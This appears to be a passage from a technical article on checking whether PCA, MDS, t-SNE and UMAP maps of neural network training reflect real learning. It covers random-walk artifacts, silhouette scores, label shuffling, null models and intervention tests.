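A bend in the map can still reflect a real change in the models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to work out a hidden linear rule from examples and used PCA to map the models' outputs during training. When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the paths first bent toward a general method that works for any rule, then turned toward one that depends on memorizing the training rules. The two axes held only 27.5% of the variance, and a random walk could also have produced a bend. But the models' error on new rules,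 which doesn't depend on the map, first fell and then rose. Distances calculated from the outputs without PCA also showed which models were close to the general method when this error was lowest.

Three checks can help to identify a curve that comes from random steps:

- Plot each axis separately against training time. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the typical signature, in which each axis is a wave with its own frequency and the slowest waves hold the most variance. That study examined a network's representations of proton numbers and found patterns, such as a split between even and odd numbers, that don't fit the signature.
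- Calculate the map again from the first half of training only. The turn in a random walk moves to the middle of the shorter period, while a real turn stays at the same checkpoint.
- Calculate the angle between successive movements in the original space. In a random walk, they are nearly perpendicular on average. If the network keeps moving in a consistent direction, the angles are smaller.

### Eight items that wander independently

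A random process looks different in a joint embedding of items because the embedding contains many paths. Suppose eight items start at the same point in a large hidden layer and each takes its own random walk. If we subtract the mean at each checkpoint, the same kind of calculation gives seven leading axes with equal eigenvalues, one for each independent contrast between the items. Together, these axes hold 81% of the variance. The distance from the center along each axis grows as sin(πt/2), where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end.

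On a flat map, the result is eight nearly straight lines running outward from the middle. The lines cover 71% of their length in the first half of training, which makes the network appear to be settling down, although the items never slow down. The map shows only two of the seven equal axes, or 23% of the variance, so some lines will run close together by chance and look like a group. A second random run would put different items together.

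When items wander independently, their lines don't share a path and then fork, because no two items ever move together. A clear fork that agrees with the original distances is therefore good evidence against independent wandering, but smooth outward movement is not.

### Groups that look too distinct

t-SNE and UMAP can make weak groups look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why. t-SNE's weight for a neighbor at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), divided by the sum of these values over all neighbors. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each value by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels in the division. The weights don't change, so neither does the map.

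In the four-item example, the squared distance is 2 between two animals or two plants, and 4 between an animal and a plant. If we add 100 to each squared distance, the distances become 10.10 and 10.20. An animal is then 1% further from a plant than from the other animal, compared with 41% before. However, t-SNE treats the two tables of distances as the same.

Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of groups with the *silhouette score*. For each item, they take its average distance to the nearest other group, subtract its average distance to its own group and divide by the larger of the two. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and 0 if the two distances are equal. In the example, it falls from 0.29 to 0.01. They prove that any dataset with groups has a counterpart with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but an arbitrarily small fraction of the original score. They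 also build a counterpart of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map is nearly indistinguishable from the original map.

This matters for training histories because random differences between items can act like the constant C. Each item's hidden representation may contain its own random part, left over from the initial weights. In many dimensions, these parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and add about the same amount to every squared distance. This added amount has little effect on t-SNE, which can help reveal structure in noisy data. But t-SNE could also show two fully separate groups at an early checkpoint, when the difference between them was still tiny compared with the random differences between all the items.

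A map can also hide groups that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the groups disappeared from the map. The original points are all about equally far apart in so many dimensions, so the added point became the nearest neighbor of most of them. In a joint embedding, items from the start of training lie near the middle and could have a similar effect, particularly if later checkpoints are far apart. A category average that a researcher adds to the map for reference could also do this.

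t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that it can't place one point more than a few times the width of the rest of the map away from the others, and in practice it rarely comes close to this limit. An item that the network treats unlike any other may therefore appear inside a group.

Agreement between UMAP and t-SNE is only weak evidence that groups are well separated. In the same experiments, UMAP, like t-SNE, drew similar groups for the real cells and the weakly grouped copy, and it was unstable when all the distances were nearly equal. Adding a single point distorted the picture less than it did with t-SNE, but adding several could still change the shapes of the groups. The silhouette score in the original space, calculated at every checkpoint, is a much better test.

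### Large distances and important distinctions

Even perfectly accurate distances can mislead a reader who assumes that the largest ones show what matters most to the network.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of 1s. Each property had its own output, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

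*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Because distance grows with the square root of variance, two groups that differ in the easy property are about three times as far apart as two that differ in the hard one. A PCA map shows two clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. In the linear theory, a mode's strength depends on how much of the correct output it explains. Both properties explain the same amount here, so the difference in distance must have another cause.

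The gap is partly caused by learning order. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still explained more variance. The rest of the gap arises because a network can calculate the hard property in several ways, each using different intermediate combinations of the four inputs, and these combinations also explain variance. When the researchers counted all of these combinations and also trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared and in some cases reversed slightly.

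In their experiments, the variance explained by the easy property kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one. Two groups on a map can therefore keep moving apart after the network has learned to distinguish them. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and image networks, but the combination of network, optimizer and task could shift or even reverse them.

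The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Networks trained on both properties had distance patterns very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard properties resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss the extreme case of encryption schemes that allow calculations on encrypted data, where the pattern of activity may reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

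Distances can change even when a network's outputs don't. In an earlier example, the hidden representations were canary (1.0, 0.5), salmon (1.0, −0.5) and oak (−1.0, 0.5). If we divide the first unit's values by 10, multiply the second unit's by 4 and adjust the output weights to compensate, every prediction stays the same. But the canary is now 0.2 from the oak and 4 from the salmon, so a map would pair the canary with the oak.

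Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed this freedom in linear networks with one hidden layer. They derived a formula for all the weights that solve a task with the lowest possible error, and many of these solutions allow almost any pattern of distances. For example, they chose weights that solve a hierarchical task perfectly but produce an MDS map shaped like an elephant.

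This freedom disappears if the weights are as small as possible overall. The training data then completely determine the distances, which reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. Networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights must also have representations that reflect the task. The stretched example suggests why, since its output weights from the first unit are ten times as large as before and magnify any error in the weights leading to that unit. Tolerating noisy inputs or performing well on new data doesn't require such representations. A network's accuracy is therefore no reason to trust its distances, but training from small starting weights is, because it tends to keep the weights small and balanced.

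### Plot the original distances

The first way to check any map of training is to graph distances measured without the map. At each checkpoint, a researcher uses all the hidden units to calculate three average distances: between members of the same narrow group (two birds), between neighboring narrow groups (a bird and a fish) and between broad groups (an animal and a plant). The researcher then plots these averages, and the ratios between them, against training time. Rogers and McClelland published a graph of such averages for their network.

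This reveals any error that comes from flattening, such as two items that overlap because an axis is missing, and it shows how large the gap between two t-SNE clusters really is. It doesn't reveal problems with the distance measure, and an average can hide a single item that joins the wrong group. Drawing a thin line for each pair of items behind the averages makes such an item easier to see.

Claims about other features of a map need the same kind of check. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) used classical MDS to reduce a digit classifier's roughly 50,000 weights to a single number per epoch. At high learning rates, two copies of the classifier with almost identical starting weights drift apart exponentially. The researchers found that the single number accurately reproduced the rate of drift measured in the full set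 of weights. This supports using the map to study the drift, but it doesn't show that the map preserves anything else.

### Report the fit at each checkpoint

The total stress of a joint map mostly measures how well the map fits the end of training. If the distances at an early checkpoint are 100 times smaller than at a late one, their errors typically add about 10,000 times less to the total, so the map could be badly wrong at the start without visibly changing it. It is better to calculate stress separately for each checkpoint and divide it by the sum of that checkpoint's squared distances.

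The share of variance that a map keeps can also change during training. Suppose a flat map of the linear four-item network shows the animal–plant axis and one single-item axis. It keeps 67% of the variance between the items at the start, 93% at time 2 and 73% at the end. The map is most accurate when the hierarchy is clearest, and becomes less accurate as the individual items separate.

These figures show when to distrust a map, but not which pairs of items it misplaces. De Bodt and colleagues mention the *Shepard diagram*, which can reveal those pairs by plotting each pair's distance on the map against its original distance. A good fit doesn't prove that a pattern is related to learning, since a random walk also fits well on a flat map.

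### Shuffle the labels

Groups can match a taxonomy by chance, especially if there are few items. To test this, a researcher gives each pair of items its distance in the proposed tree, such as 1 for two birds, 2 for a bird and a fish, and 3 for an animal and a plant. The score is the correlation between these distances and the values in the dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then shuffles the names of the items many times and counts how often the score is at least as high as with the original names.

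There are 40,320 ways to assign names to Rogers and McClelland's eight items, but they produce only 315 different trees, because swapping the two birds, for example, doesn't change the tree. Under random naming, a perfect match has a probability of 1/315. The four-item network has only three different trees, so the probability is 1/3, which is too high for the test to be useful.

The test should cover each level separately. A network that had learned only to separate animals from plants would fit nine of the 315 trees equally well. The resulting probability, 0.03, is below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the network didn't separate birds from fish. To test the second level, the researcher shuffles names only within the animals and within the plants. With eight items this leaves nine arrangements, so the probability can't be lower than 1/9, which is above 0.05. With four birds, four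 fish, four trees and four flowers, there are 1,225 arrangements.

Shuffling the labels identifies accidental groups, but it can't show where a real group came from. Pictures of birds may resemble one another before training, in which case the labels would match the groups from the first checkpoint.

### Compare with null models

A *null model* is a process without the structure of interest, which a researcher runs through the same analysis to see whether it produces the same picture. Three null models are particularly useful for maps of training.

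The first control is an untrained network, or preferably several with different random weights. If it already shows the groups, they come from the inputs. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so finding it in the trained network wouldn't be evidence of learning. An untrained network has no training history, so it can't explain smooth paths or the order of splits.

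The second comparison is a random walk with the same step sizes as the real network, since networks often move less as training goes on. Over the whole of training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's models resembled a random walk with shrinking steps more than one with equal steps. When each item has its own input unit, each item can take its own walk. Randomizing the changes in the weights and recalculating the representations works better for images, because random weight changes still move the representations of similar images in similar directions. This comparison can identify arcs, apparent slowing and high shares of variance that don't require learning, but it can't identify a network that learns all its distinctions at the same rate.

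That is the purpose of the third null model, in which all distances grow in proportion. The researcher takes the final arrangement of the items, scales it down for each earlier checkpoint to match the average distance there, and adds the random differences from the start of training. Suppose these random differences put every pair of items 0.2 apart, and the final distances without them are 0.8 within a group and 2.4 between groups:

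| Growth completed | Within a group | Between groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.22 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 2.41 | 2.9 |

The ratio rises throughout, but in the invented example of progressive differentiation, which ends with the same distances, it rises to 20 and then falls to 3.

But random drift can also produce a peak, so a peak doesn't prove that the network has learned to tell individual items apart. Suppose items in different groups are 2.0 apart and items in the same group are 0.5 apart, a ratio of 4. If each item then moves in its own random direction, adding 1 to every squared distance, the ratio falls to 2, which leaves a peak in the curve.

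### Repeat the training and change the distance

Retraining from different random weights can show whether differences that appear late in training are learned or come from random drift. If the data drive these differences, the same pairs of items should end up close together in every run, whereas drift will produce a different pattern within each group each time. Researchers should compare the runs' dissimilarity matrices rather than their maps, because separately computed maps may differ only by a rotation or by the choice between two nearly equal axes.

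Repetition doesn't reveal errors that every run shares, such as a path bent by a saturating measure or groups exaggerated by t-SNE, so it also helps to repeat the analysis with another distance measure. If a bend disappears with Euclidean distance, the original measure caused it. But two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because cosine distance ignores the growth in length that Euclidean distance includes. The researcher then has to say which distance the claim is about.

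### Change the representation and observe the output

None of these checks shows whether the network uses the distinction that appears on the map. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) treat a pattern of activity as a representation only if researchers can reliably read the information from it and changing the pattern changes the system's behavior in the expected way.

In the linear four-item network, the canary and the salmon differ along only one axis. Reversing the canary's position on that axis makes its hidden representation identical to the salmon's, so the trained network predicts "swim" instead of "fly". In the stretched network, moving the canary by only 0.2 along the first unit gives it the oak's representation and therefore the oak's predictions. The test can reveal an important distinction that is almost invisible on the map, or show that a large gap has no effect on the output.

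A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the information in a direction that the intervention didn't change, or the output weights may not yet have learned to use it. In Pythia, the hidden representation showed whether a subject was singular or plural before the model could choose between "is" and "are". Intervening along the direction that separates singular from plural might have had no effect at that checkpoint and a clear effect later. A positive result can also mislead if the intervention moves the representation somewhere no real input does. Replacing the canary's position with that of a real salmon is therefore safer than moving it an arbitrary distance. Repeating the test at every checkpoint shows when the output begins to depend on the distinction.
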